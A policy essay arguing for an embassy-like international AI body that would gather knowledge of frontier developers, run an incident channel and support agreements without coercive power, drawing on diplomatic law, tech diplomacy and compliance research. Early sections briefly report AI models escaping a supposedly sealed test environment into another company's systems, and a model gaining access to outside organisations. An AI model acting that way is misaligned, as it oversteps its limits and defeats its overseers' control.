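# An embassy-like international body for AI: knowledge of developers, secure communication and support for agreements without coercive power

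## What an embassy-like AI body would be for

An embassy-like body for artificial intelligence (AI) would be an international organisation that knows the leading AI developers well, carries secure messages between governments and companies, and helps states make and run agreements about AI. It would work by consent, so it could not order a company to do anything, enter a building uninvited, or punish a state that broke a promise. In this it would resemble an embassy, whose staff can watch, talk and negotiate in a foreign capital only as long as the host government lets them stay. No such body exists for AI. People have proposed stronger bodies, such as an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and weaker ones, such as a panel of scientists that writes reports, which the United Nations now has.

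### Who builds frontier AI, and who can see it

A frontier AI developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and Moonshot AI and Alibaba in China. The threshold for a frontier model is a matter of convention. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the one in a 2025 Californian statute, which is more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training. According to outside estimates as of 30 July 2026, none of the twenty jurisdictions, which include Britain, Japan, India and the European Union, had a developer above that threshold. France and Canada came closest, with Mistral AI and Cohere. A lower threshold might add one or two countries, but the United States and China would still be far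 ahead. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

Every other government has to deal with models from companies that, as Schwab and colleagues put it, "it cannot license or tax". It learns about these models mainly from what the developers publish, from the press, and, if it has good ones, from its intelligence services. But developers choose what to publish, reporters hear about trouble late, and intelligence is awkward to share with a treaty partner.

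Developers also have reasons to withhold information. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, point to commercial incentives to keep a system's capabilities secret and security incentives to do the same with its vulnerabilities. The security motive is often a good one, since attackers can exploit a published flaw. They find that regulators mostly rely on developers' own reports or on access that developers grant voluntarily. Limited public funding is part of the problem. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) with £100 million over two years, which is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week. The United Nations panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model at all, so greater access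 alone would not help everyone.

A government can learn some of what it needs to know by testing a released model from outside. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how quickly this can happen: Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, and a week later the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint assessment of its hacking skills. Both are AI security institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models. But some things never show up in a released model. No test of a finished product would have revealed the arrangement OpenAI disclosed the same month, in which several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in a test environment the company believed was sealed, got out and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face.

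The European Union has the strongest enforcement powers of the jurisdictions without a frontier developer. Its AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act since August 2026. According to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office reviewed documents that OpenAI had volunteered about the Hugging Face affair and that Anthropic had volunteered about a model that gained access to three outside organisations. It judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction outside the EU in their sample that places a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

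Users can also lose access they already have. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use its Mythos and Fable models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the company switched the models off for everybody because it could not sort its users by nationality at short notice. International access to Fable, the more widely used model, returned on 1 July, but Mythos took longer. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the order cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, while some early testers, such as the network-equipment firm Cisco, kept a preview version. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, after negotiations between Brussels and the company, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic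 grants access* (2026).

Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries "dependent states", to varying degrees. The terms refer to supply, but they also fit knowledge. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a standing process for the government to review frontier models before release, so it can examine a model that Kenya or Japan will first learn about on launch day. The two producer states are presumably in a similar position to Kenya with respect to each other's developers, except that they have much larger intelligence services. Even they therefore have something to gain from an embassy-like body.

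### What kind of organisation it would be

An international organisation is a standing body that states set up together, usually by treaty. States can join as members and can leave. The founders give the organisation a mandate, which defines its tasks and limits what it may do. Its permanent staff, called the secretariat, answer to the organisation rather than to their home governments. Most of its budget comes from its members.

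*International AI Institutions*, a review by Maas and Villalobos (2023) for the Institute for Law & AI, uses the term more loosely. It includes full organisations such as the World Health Organization, small units that serve a single treaty, such as the Implementation Support Unit of the Biological Weapons Convention, and informal groupings such as the G7. An embassy-like body could be a full organisation or a small treaty unit, but it could not be an informal grouping, because it needs people who stay in post long enough for a developer to know and trust them.

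Nobody appears to have published a detailed blueprint for an AI body called an "embassy", so one has to reconstruct the strongest version of the idea from its three functions and its one restriction. There are related proposals, however. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), from the United Nations University, called for "safe spaces for high-trust skill and knowledge transfer" between developers and regulators, and advised the UN against rushing into enforceable rules.

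The body's first purpose would be close knowledge, meaning current, first-hand understanding of a developer's models, plans, safeguards and people, beyond what the developer publishes. The body would keep a small technical staff near each frontier developer, in California and, if Beijing agreed, in China. The staff would know the safety teams by name, hear about a model before its release, and watch or run tests where the developer allowed it. Member governments would receive the staff's judgements, for instance that a safeguard exists and works roughly as its developer describes, without the details that a rival or a hacker could use.

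The body would also run an incident channel, a standing line with named staff and agreed message formats, to carry messages about serious AI incidents. A serious AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, major harm or escapes its operator's intended limits. Suppose the systems that OpenAI's models broke into had belonged to a hospital network in Brazil. Someone at OpenAI would have had to work out whom to call there, and the person who answered would have had to decide whether the call was a hoax. An incident channel would settle both questions beforehand. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*, an online survey of international efforts, lists no existing initiative under emergency response.

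Its third job would be to support agreements. Staff would brief negotiators on what is technically possible, host talks and offer draft wording. Once an agreement was in place, they would collect members' reports, arrange meetings and answer questions from ministries with few AI staff. The body might also help with verification, which means using evidence to check that a party does what it has agreed to do, but only where that party gave it access.

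The body would have no coercive power, meaning that it could not penalize a state or company for failing to comply, or enter and inspect against its will. Developers would probably speak more freely to a visitor who cannot fine them. A more practical reason for the limit is that the states that matter most would refuse anything stronger, so an inspectorate set up now might well lack the United States and China, the two countries it would most need to inspect. The Chatham House paper argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by international agreement, and that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

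Because the body would have no coercive power, a developer with something to hide can stop responding to it. The body's functions can also conflict, because a company may hesitate to confide in people who also help governments draft limits on its models.

### Where it falls among the proposed AI institutions

Two classifications from 2023 cover most of the alternatives. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) begins with eight functions in two groups. The first group, research and diffusion, includes safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and widening access to it. The second, rulemaking and enforcement, includes setting safety standards, helping countries implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing power and data.

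From these they assemble four model institutions, and they are frank about the weak points of each:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. The research it could draw on is thin, and politics might get into its findings.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Standards take years and AI moves faster, and states need some reason to sign up.
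- A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced AI and share it with countries that lack it. In doing so it might spread dangerous capabilities.
- An AI Safety Project would gather researchers for technical safety work on the scale of CERN, the European physics laboratory. Developers might not give it their best models, and it could draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful.

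The embassy-like body would do a little consensus-building and give a fair amount of help with implementation. Its monitoring would be limited to self-reporting by states, the mildest kind Ho and colleagues describe. The eight functions don't include secure communication or knowing the developers. Knowing the developers comes up mainly as a difficulty, because a Safety Project might fail to get "model access". Winning that access would be a large part of an embassy-like body's job.

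Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models. The last column of the table below compares the embassy-like body with each model.

| Model | Familiar example | What an embassy-like body would share with it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | A common factual picture, though much of it would come from confidential contact |
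| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | OECD, G20 | Hosting talks and helping with drafts; the members would set any norms |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization | Help with putting agreed policy into national practice, but no certifying or regulating |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA safeguards | Voluntary transparency measures at most |
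| Stabilisation and emergency response | World Health Organization's emergency alerts | Early warning; governments and companies would handle the response |
| International joint research | CERN | Nothing |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Nothing |

An embassy-like body best matches the emergency response model, but only in part. That model is one of the less developed ones, and Maas and Villalobos found relatively few proposals for it and hardly any published criticism. They worry that warning and coordination may come too slowly once a dangerous system is already loose. They also sketch hybrids for later research. One of these, a forum that combines scientific and political consensus-building and possibly emergency response, is closer to an embassy-like body than any single model, but it lacks the standing relationship with developers.

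An embassy-like body fits no existing category, but this matters less now than it would have when people expected a single agency to govern AI. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that several overlapping bodies are more likely, each with its own members and tasks and none in charge of the others. A small organisation with an unusual set of duties could fit into such a system. It could also end up duplicating the work of the other bodies, a risk the paper identifies for the system as a whole.

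### Five premises

The case for the body rests on five claims about how companies and governments would behave, some more fundamental than others. The body cannot exist without a host and a budget, and developers will not confide in an organisation that leaks. But a warning line might be worth having even if developers told its staff very little between emergencies.

1. Developers and states would tell the body what matters, although it could not make them.
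2. The body could keep their secrets, both from outsiders and from those of its own members who would like to have them.
3. Governments and companies would use its lines in a crisis, when lawyers and rivals give them every reason to stay silent.
4. Its help would make agreements on AI likelier, or better, than the ones states would reach without it.
5. Enough states would host it, join it and pay for it, which in practice means that the United States and China would at least have to tolerate it.

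## What embassies do and which of their features an AI body could have

An embassy is one state's permanent office in another. The *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961) sets the rules for embassies. Almost every state has joined it, and most comply. Denza's 2009 introduction to the convention, written for the United Nations, attributes this compliance partly to reciprocity, because a government that mistreats foreign diplomats has its own diplomats abroad who may suffer for it. An embassy-like AI body would lack that protection. It would also spend much of its time dealing with companies, which have no duties under the convention.

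### What an embassy is for

Under Article 3 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, an embassy has five main functions: representing its home state, protecting the interests of that state and its citizens, negotiating with the host government, finding out what is happening in the host country and reporting it home, and promoting friendly relations, including scientific ones.

Most of the AI body's work would be finding out and reporting. An embassy may do this "by all lawful means", which covers reading newspapers, going to conferences and taking people to lunch, but not theft or bribery. The body would have fewer lawful means at an AI developer. An engineer who describes an unreleased model over lunch has probably broken an employment contract and may have disclosed a trade secret, and a company that found out would have good reason to stop inviting the body's staff. Diplomats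 can get to know people the host government would rather they didn't meet, but the body's staff would need the company's permission for nearly everything they learned.

The body would also differ from an embassy in negotiations, because it would help all sides reach an agreement instead of bargaining for one of them. It would have less to do under an embassy's remaining functions. It would have no citizens to protect, and if it took up Brazil's complaint against OpenAI, OpenAI would have less reason to treat it as neutral the next time.

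### Protections and limits

According to the convention's preamble, diplomats have legal privileges so that they can do this work, not for their personal benefit. The table compares the main privileges and limits with what an AI body could reasonably ask for.

| Article | Rule for an embassy | Nearest equivalent for an AI body |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Host officials may not enter the premises without the head of mission's consent, and the host must protect them from intruders | The same rule for the body's own offices, but not for a desk inside a developer's building |
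| 24 | Archives and documents are inviolable, wherever they are | The same rule, extended to papers that developers lend |
| 27 | The embassy may communicate freely on official business, in code if it likes, and the host may not open or hold its diplomatic bag | Encrypted links to members and developers |
| 29 and 31 | The host may not arrest diplomats, prosecute them or make them testify, and people can sue them only in a few kinds of civil case | Immunity for official acts only, with perhaps more for the director |
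| 41 | Diplomats must obey local law and stay out of the host's internal affairs | The same duties, including silence on the host's own AI bills |
| 9 | The host may expel any diplomat at any time, without giving reasons | The host may object to an official, with reasons and some form of review |

Denza considers secure communication probably the most essential of these immunities. It was the one states argued over most in 1961. Only technologically advanced countries then operated radio transmitters in their embassies, and the others worried about equipment they could not inspect. Embassies got the right to use codes, but they still need the host's consent for a transmitter. An AI body would probably face a similar argument about its computers, especially if it wanted to run a developer's model on its own machines.

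Article 41's ban on interfering in the host state's internal affairs would be awkward in a different way. The body could tell its members what it thought of a Californian company's safeguards, since reporting is its job. But if its staff told a congressional committee, uninvited, that a bill was too weak, the US government could fairly call that interference.

Two lesser rules would also affect the body. An embassy needs the host's express consent to open an office outside the city where it sits (Article 12), and a government could easily refuse one near a laboratory. Staff who are citizens or permanent residents of the host country have immunity only for official acts, and junior staff may get less (Article 38). Many of the engineers best able to judge an American model are American, so they would have only this limited protection if the body hired them in California.

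### Many members and no hostages

An embassy serves one state. Article 6 of the convention lets two or more states appoint the same person as head of mission unless the host objects, which is the nearest the convention comes to a shared embassy. That ambassador still reports to each government separately and can tell one something without telling the others. An international organisation normally owes the same service to all its members. If Britain and China both belonged to the body, a developer in San Francisco would have to assume that China could learn anything Britain learned through the body, and would therefore decide what to say based on the member it trusted least.

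The body also could not retaliate. Denza describes a state's diplomats abroad as "in a sense hostages" to its own good behaviour, and Article 47 lets a state restrict a foreign embassy in return for similar treatment of its own. An international organisation has no territory, so it receives no ambassadors it could expel. Offices in both California and China would restore a little reciprocity, because each government would know that closing the office on its own soil might mean losing the one in the other country. Smaller hosts and companies would not face this pressure.

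### Diplomats in Silicon Valley

Several governments have nevertheless sent diplomats to companies. Denmark was the first. In 2017 it appointed Casper Klynge, who had served in Kosovo and Afghanistan, as ambassador to the technology industry, with an office in Palo Alto. According to the New York Times' *The World's First Ambassador to the Tech Industry* (2019), after two years he had a team of about eleven, with seven in California, three in Denmark and one in China, but had never met the heads of Facebook, Google or Apple. He waited nine months for a meeting with a senior executive at one large company, which he declined to name. He got a tour of the headquarters and a short rant about European regulation, and then the executive said he had no time for the meeting.

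Part of the trouble was that Klynge's role was unclear. He told the Internet Health Report that the two sides had no "common understanding" of what an embassy was about, and a Facebook spokesman later said that it had taken the company a few meetings to work out his role. Klynge had been careful not to come across as a regulator, but eight months into the job, when the Mountain View Voice published *Denmark’s ambassador to Silicon Valley is articulate, level-headed and done playing nice* (2018), he had taken a harder tone in public.

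Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, did speak regularly with Denmark's tech ambassador. Elsewhere the ambassador relied on junior employees, former staff, smaller competitors and campaign groups, and his team sent cables to Copenhagen about what was happening inside the companies. He found Chinese companies more willing to discuss politics than American ones, which is mildly encouraging for an AI body that would need to talk to both. After a terrorist killed a Danish citizen in Morocco in 2018, the ambassador quickly reached people at Facebook and Google to have the video of the killing taken down. *Responsibility*, by the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, reports that from 2021 to 2023 large companies changed their conduct in at least five cases that the office had raised for Danish authorities.

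Denmark's results may overstate what an office with no power behind it can achieve. Denmark belongs to the European Union, whose competition commissioner at the time, Margrethe Vestager, was also Danish and had fined technology companies billions of dollars. Klynge often had to explain to executives that he worked separately from her, but some of them may have taken his calls because of her. In 2020 he left to run European government affairs for Microsoft, the company that had been most open to him. Article 42 bars serving diplomats from doing business for profit in the host country but doesn't cover jobs they take after leaving, so an AI body would need its own rule on later employment.

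The ambassador's post later moved to Copenhagen, but *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy*, by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark, still lists an office in Silicon Valley. More than two dozen countries have since appointed technology diplomats of some kind, according to *Studying Tech Diplomacy* (Bjola and Kornprobst, 2025). Most poorer countries have none. *Why more lower-income nations are engaging in tech diplomacy* (Cheney, 2022) reports that Brazil had an envoy in Silicon Valley and Senegal was considering a digital ambassador, but found few other examples. A shared office would probably help these countries most, since a ministry that cannot spare anyone for California could still read the body's reports.

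The European Union's office in San Francisco resembles the proposed body more closely, because it reports to institutions that serve 27 countries. It opened in September 2022 under the EU's delegation in Washington, according to *EU opens new Office in San Francisco to reinforce its Digital Diplomacy* (2022), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. It had five staff, according to Wanat's *Meet the man tasked with opening Silicon Valley to European tech* (2023). Its head, Gerard de Graaf, had been responsible in Brussels for the EU's two main laws on large online platforms. In EU Cyber Direct's interview *From Westphalia to San Francisco*, he called the office the EU's "eyes and ears" and said it was not "a sheriff outpost", since officials in Brussels enforce the rules.

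De Graaf had to meet the large companies one at a time, because they do not like to talk in front of competitors. An AI body should expect the same. During a wave of layoffs, most of the companies told his office and Brussels that they would spare their safety and security teams as far as possible. That was useful to know, but the office probably had to take their word for it. The office also does a lot of ordinary diplomacy. The EEAS lists panel discussions on EU law, visits by politicians and, in November 2025, a European film festival.

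The EU's office in San Francisco did not get it early access to Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking skills had alarmed European governments. By May 2026 the European Commission had met the company four or five times, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. The privacy professionals' association IAPP reported that Anthropic had also turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU agency ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Senior Commission officials then travelled to San Francisco to press the company in person. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said it needed clearance from the US government before it could give foreign governments access.

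After the US export order of 12 June, the EU had to take its case to the White House. Late that month the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that Anthropic had invited ENISA to use the model but that the agency still had no working access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA got access in September, three months after the first selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). OpenAI had already given the agency its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express.

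The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that a developer's own attitude matters, but for Mythos the US government's permission mattered more. The outcome also does not clearly show whether diplomacy works without coercion, because a Commission spokesman had said in the spring that the EU would use its new enforcement powers to get Mythos if it had to. Access came a month after those powers took effect.

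AI security institutes can test developers' models, which diplomats cannot do, and a developer may well want a list of its model's flaws before release. Britain's institute announced a San Francisco office in May 2024, partly to recruit engineers and partly to be near the American companies. But its staff have no right to enter a laboratory, just as Klynge had none.

### What would replace diplomatic status

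The body's staff would not be diplomats under the Vienna Convention, because they would not represent a state. International organisations get their protection from a host state agreement, a treaty between the organisation and the country where it is based. The usual standard is functional immunity, legal protection limited to what the organisation's official work requires. For example, an official could not be sued over a report she wrote for work, but she could be sued over a car crash on her day off. Denza notes that many organisations still use the Vienna Convention as a reference point for protecting their premises, archives and senior officers.

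The United Nations has had such rules since 1946, in its convention on privileges and immunities. In the United States the main statute is the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945. It generally covers organisations that the country takes part in and that the president has designated by executive order. The president can also withdraw the privileges by executive order. An AI body that the United States tolerated but did not join would therefore probably need an act of Congress to receive them.

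American law also protects international organisations less than it once did. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court held that they have only the immunity that foreign governments now have, so they can be sued over their commercial activities. A lawyer could argue that a confidentiality contract with an AI company is a commercial activity.

A host state agreement would bind the government but not the developers. The body would need a contract with each developer setting out what the company will show, which of the body's staff may enter, what they may tell members, and how much notice either side must give before ending the arrangement. Immunity makes these contracts harder to enforce. Developers would want to be able to sue if their secrets leaked, so they would be reluctant to confide in a body that is immune from lawsuits. The UN's convention addresses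 this problem by requiring the UN to provide another way to settle contract disputes. For an AI body, this would probably be private arbitration.

No contract could have exempted the body's staff from the order of 12 June, which covered even Anthropic's own non-citizen staff (The Next Web, 2026). The body's Japanese or Kenyan officials in San Francisco would have lost access to Mythos immediately despite their immunity, which protects them from arrest but does not oblige anyone to show them a model. The host state agreement would therefore need to include a standing export licence for the body's staff, and the US government would almost certainly insist on the right to suspend that licence.

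### Three hard cases

**A court wants a developer's documents.** Suppose an AI agent disables a hospital's network, patients die, and their families sue the developer in California. They learn that the company sent the body a frank account of what went wrong, and a judge orders the body to produce it. An embassy could refuse, because Article 24 of the Vienna Convention bars the host from seizing its papers or allowing their use in court. Whether the body could refuse might depend on how its protection is worded. The Vienna Convention protects documents "of the mission", and the families' lawyer could say that the account still belongs to the developer. The UN's 1946 convention is the better one to copy because it also covers documents "held by" the organisation.

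The families could still get the developer's copy of a document from the developer, so a company could not hide evidence by giving it to the body. But only the body would have its staff's notes, which might decide the case if, perhaps, an official had visited a week earlier and thought a safeguard looked weak. If a court obtained those notes even once, developers would be much less willing to let anyone take notes again. The director could waive the protection, and the founders would have to specify when. A sensible rule might require the developer's consent to release its own papers and let the director decide whether to release the staff's notes, though the director would face heavy pressure to do so after a fatal accident.

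A state can expel a diplomat without explanation, and a developer can similarly bar one of the body's officials by cancelling her visitor's badge. It might have a good reason, such as her past work for a competitor, or it might want to avoid her questions. The body could not insist on sending her, but its contract could make exclusions harder to abuse. The developer would have to give the director its reasons in confidence and accept a replacement within, say, two weeks. The body would also tell its members each year how many officials each company had turned away.

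Excluding staff by nationality would do more damage. If American developers refused all of the body's Chinese staff, perhaps on their government's instructions, Chinese developers would presumably refuse its American staff. The body could keep working, but each country would then depend on staff from third countries for information about the other.

**A member uses the office as cover for spying.** Embassies have long housed spies, and the usual remedy is expulsion, because the host may not arrest a diplomat. Denza recalls that after someone fired from the Libyan mission in London and killed a policewoman, Britain broke off relations and everyone inside left under immunity. An official of an international organisation has less protection. In 1986 the FBI arrested Gennadi Zakharov, a Soviet physicist on the UN's staff in New York, for espionage. He had no diplomatic immunity, and functional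 immunity did not apply because spying was not part of his job. Moscow then arrested an American journalist, and Zakharov went home within weeks as part of a deal, so he still benefited from his government's power to retaliate.

Governments would be tempted to place spies on the AI body's staff, who could enter laboratories that a rival's diplomats never see. Refusing staff on loan from governments and paying everyone itself would reduce this risk, but an intelligence service could still recruit people after they were hired. If the host government had evidence that an official was spying, the director would have to suspend him and waive his immunity quickly, or developers would stop admitting the body's staff. The host could also invent a charge to get rid of an official it disliked. An embassy's government would respond by expelling one of the host's diplomats, but the AI body could only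 take the dispute to arbitration, and the official would be home long before a ruling.

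## Influence without the power to compel

An embassy-like body could not penalise a state or company, or enter its premises uninvited. A competition regulator uses coercive power when it fines a software company, as does a tax inspector who enters an office with a warrant. A loss counts as coercion only if an organisation causes it deliberately and controls it. A fall in an AI developer's share price after a critical report is not coercion, because the report's writers did not choose the size of the loss and could not have cancelled it.

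### Pressure short of coercion

International organisations often put pressure on governments without coercing them in this sense. A government can ignore their published findings if it accepts the embarrassment, and it can skip the meetings they convene.

Meetings can still give members influence over a state that values those meetings. In 1989 the members of the treaty on trade in endangered species banned the ivory trade. Japan, a major trader, had the right to opt out. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) reports talk at the time that Japan would lose its bid to host the next meeting if it opted out. Japan accepted the ban. The United States had also hinted at trade sanctions, so it is hard to know how much the possible loss of the meeting mattered.

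Offering a benefit on conditions is not coercive if the recipient can refuse and be no worse off, but withdrawing something a member already depends on is. If an embassy-like AI body cut members off from its incident channel for not filing reports, it would be penalising them. This would be reckless, since the next warning might concern a model loose in that member's own networks. A safer rule would be to send warnings to every member, whether or not it was in good standing.

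Verification also depends on permission unless somebody can punish a refusal. Under New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, each country inspected the other's forces. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that Russia had stopped allowing inspections by August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States could revoke Russian inspectors' visas, but it could not make Russia readmit American inspectors.

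Referring a case to somebody who can punish is harder to classify. The organisation making the referral imposes no penalty itself, but it knows that one may follow. It is indirectly coercive, because others punish based on its findings.

### Peer review, blacklists and referral

The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, relies on peer review. Officials from a couple of member countries typically examine another member with help from the secretariat, a committee discusses the draft report, and the OECD publishes it without imposing a fine. In 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by the defence company BAE Systems. The OECD's working group on bribery objected, and in 2008 it published a harsh review of British bribery law. Parliament passed a new Bribery Act in 2010, though British lawyers had been calling for a new law for years.

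OECD peer review is non-coercive, but only barely in this case, because the reviewers had warned that trading partners and development banks might need to check British companies more carefully, which would have taken those companies time and money.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created to set standards against money laundering, issues warnings of this kind systematically. FATF (2026) defines its "grey list" as countries that have promised to fix weaknesses in their controls within agreed timeframes. It also keeps a blacklist of countries for which it asks other governments to act. On 30 October 2026 it took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Iran, North Korea and Burma stayed on the blacklist. FATF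 calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only for extra checks on business with Burma.

Grey-listing does not formally restrict anyone's transactions, but it seems to be expensive for the listed country. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, estimate that banking and capital inflows to a listed country fall by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, and that only 40 to 70 per cent of the effect reverses after delisting. They think foreign banks cause the fall, because listing triggers compliance rules that make customers in the country harder to serve.

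The size of the effect is uncertain. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) studied 89 emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017 and put the fall in capital inflows at 7.6 per cent of GDP, while several earlier studies had found little or no effect. The 2026 estimate is meant to cover only the effect of the listing itself, not whatever banks had already done during FATF's long evaluation.

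National regulators help give FATF's lists practical effect. In June 2026 the Securities Commission of The Bahamas told firms to consider the grey list in their risk assessments, while noting that FATF did not call for enhanced checks on those countries (*Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions*, 2026). In Britain, HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) covers both changes to FATF's lists and the rules on extra checks for customers in high-risk countries.

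FATF has no formal power to punish, but it coerces indirectly. An AI body could come to do the same. If governments began to consult its yearly count of the officials each developer had turned away when deciding whose models to buy, the count would work like FATF's grey list, even if the founders hadn't intended it to. Developers might then admit more officials but tell them less.

The IAEA is designed to leave most coercion to the UN Security Council. Its inspectors check that states are not secretly building nuclear weapons, and its board can report a state to the Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Wasil and colleagues stress that the agency cannot take such action itself. Its statute does allow the board some small penalties, such as suspending technical assistance. States accept inspections by agreement, so if a government refuses entry, the inspectors have to leave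 and report the refusal.

Iran shows how slowly referral can work. An Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear programme in 2002, but the board did not report Iran to the Security Council until 2006. Sanctions followed, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme and closer inspection in exchange for relief. The United States left that deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although IAEA inspectors had found that Iran was complying. In June 2025 the board again declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. Israel had planned the attack well beforehand, but Iranian officials blamed the agency for helping to justify it, and Iran suspended cooperation.

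Some members of an embassy-like body could punish developers on their own, even though the body itself would not refer cases to anyone. The EU's AI Office, for example, might learn that the body's staff doubted one of OpenAI's safeguards and then open an inquiry. OpenAI would then have good reason to see the body as working for the regulator. The members would have to agree not to use confidential findings against developers, but the body could not compel them to keep that promise either.

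### Do states keep agreements that nobody enforces?

An embassy-like body could more easily do without coercive power if states mostly kept their agreements anyway. Chayes and Chayes, two lawyers who had served in American administrations, begin by assuming that states tend to comply. They acknowledge that nobody can prove either this or the opposite view, that states comply only when it suits them. But they think their assumption is plausible because officials have little time to reconsider every commitment, governments shape treaties to fit their interests before signing, and most officials feel bound by law.

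They also argue that deliberate cheating is rare. They cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who surveyed two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty "theoretically interesting" cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of compliance.

In their view, most apparent breaches have more ordinary causes. One is ambiguous wording. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences required early-warning radars to stand "along the periphery" of a country's territory, and American and Soviet lawyers could argue about whether 400 kilometres from the border counted. Governments may also lack the capacity to do what they promised. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of them. Most of the others were developing countries that could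 not collect the data without help. Finally, a government may need years to change an industry after signing a treaty.

If Chayes and Chayes are right about these causes, the remedies are clearer rules, technical help and repeatedly asking a government to explain itself until it runs out of excuses. Their best example is a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Moscow claimed for years that the radar tracked objects in space, but eventually admitted that it breached an arms control treaty and agreed to dismantle it. The treaty stayed in force throughout. However, Washington had tied progress on future arms agreements to the radar, so Moscow also stood to lose something by refusing.

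Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high. But they argue that this is weak evidence about whether enforcement matters, because states choose which treaties to sign. They compare it to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched from Mahler to easier music by Haydn.

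Downs and colleagues measure how demanding an agreement is by its "depth", which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The SALT II arms treaty was shallow by this standard because it allowed the two superpowers' nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent. They also cite research suggesting that the Montreal Protocol mostly formalised cuts that polluters were already willing to make.

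A model of tariffs shows why the depth of an agreement matters. Without a treaty, two countries would each charge a 100 per cent tariff. A 5 per cent reduction is stable if anyone who cheats faces two rounds of retaliation. But as the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the retaliation has to last longer. Even a threat to retaliate forever supports a cut of only about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the values the modellers chose, but the pattern does not.

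Downs and colleagues also describe cheating that confusion cannot explain. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s allowed aircraft carriers converted from battle cruisers to displace up to 33,000 tons, but two American ones displaced closer to 36,000. An Italian and a Japanese cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. In trade, governments broke the rules mainly because domestic industries wanted protection. The United States threatened or imposed retaliation in half of the cases it took to the world trade system between 1974 and 1994. When states made deeper trade commitments in the 1990s, they also made retaliation easier.

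Both sides cite the history of oil tankers. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but captains widely ignored them. In 1978 governments began to require new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance rose to nearly 100 per cent. Chayes and Chayes consider this a better-designed rule because officials in port can check for the tanks without having to know what a captain did in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, at a cost of about $20,000 a day. Detection and punishment improved together, so this case cannot show which mattered more.

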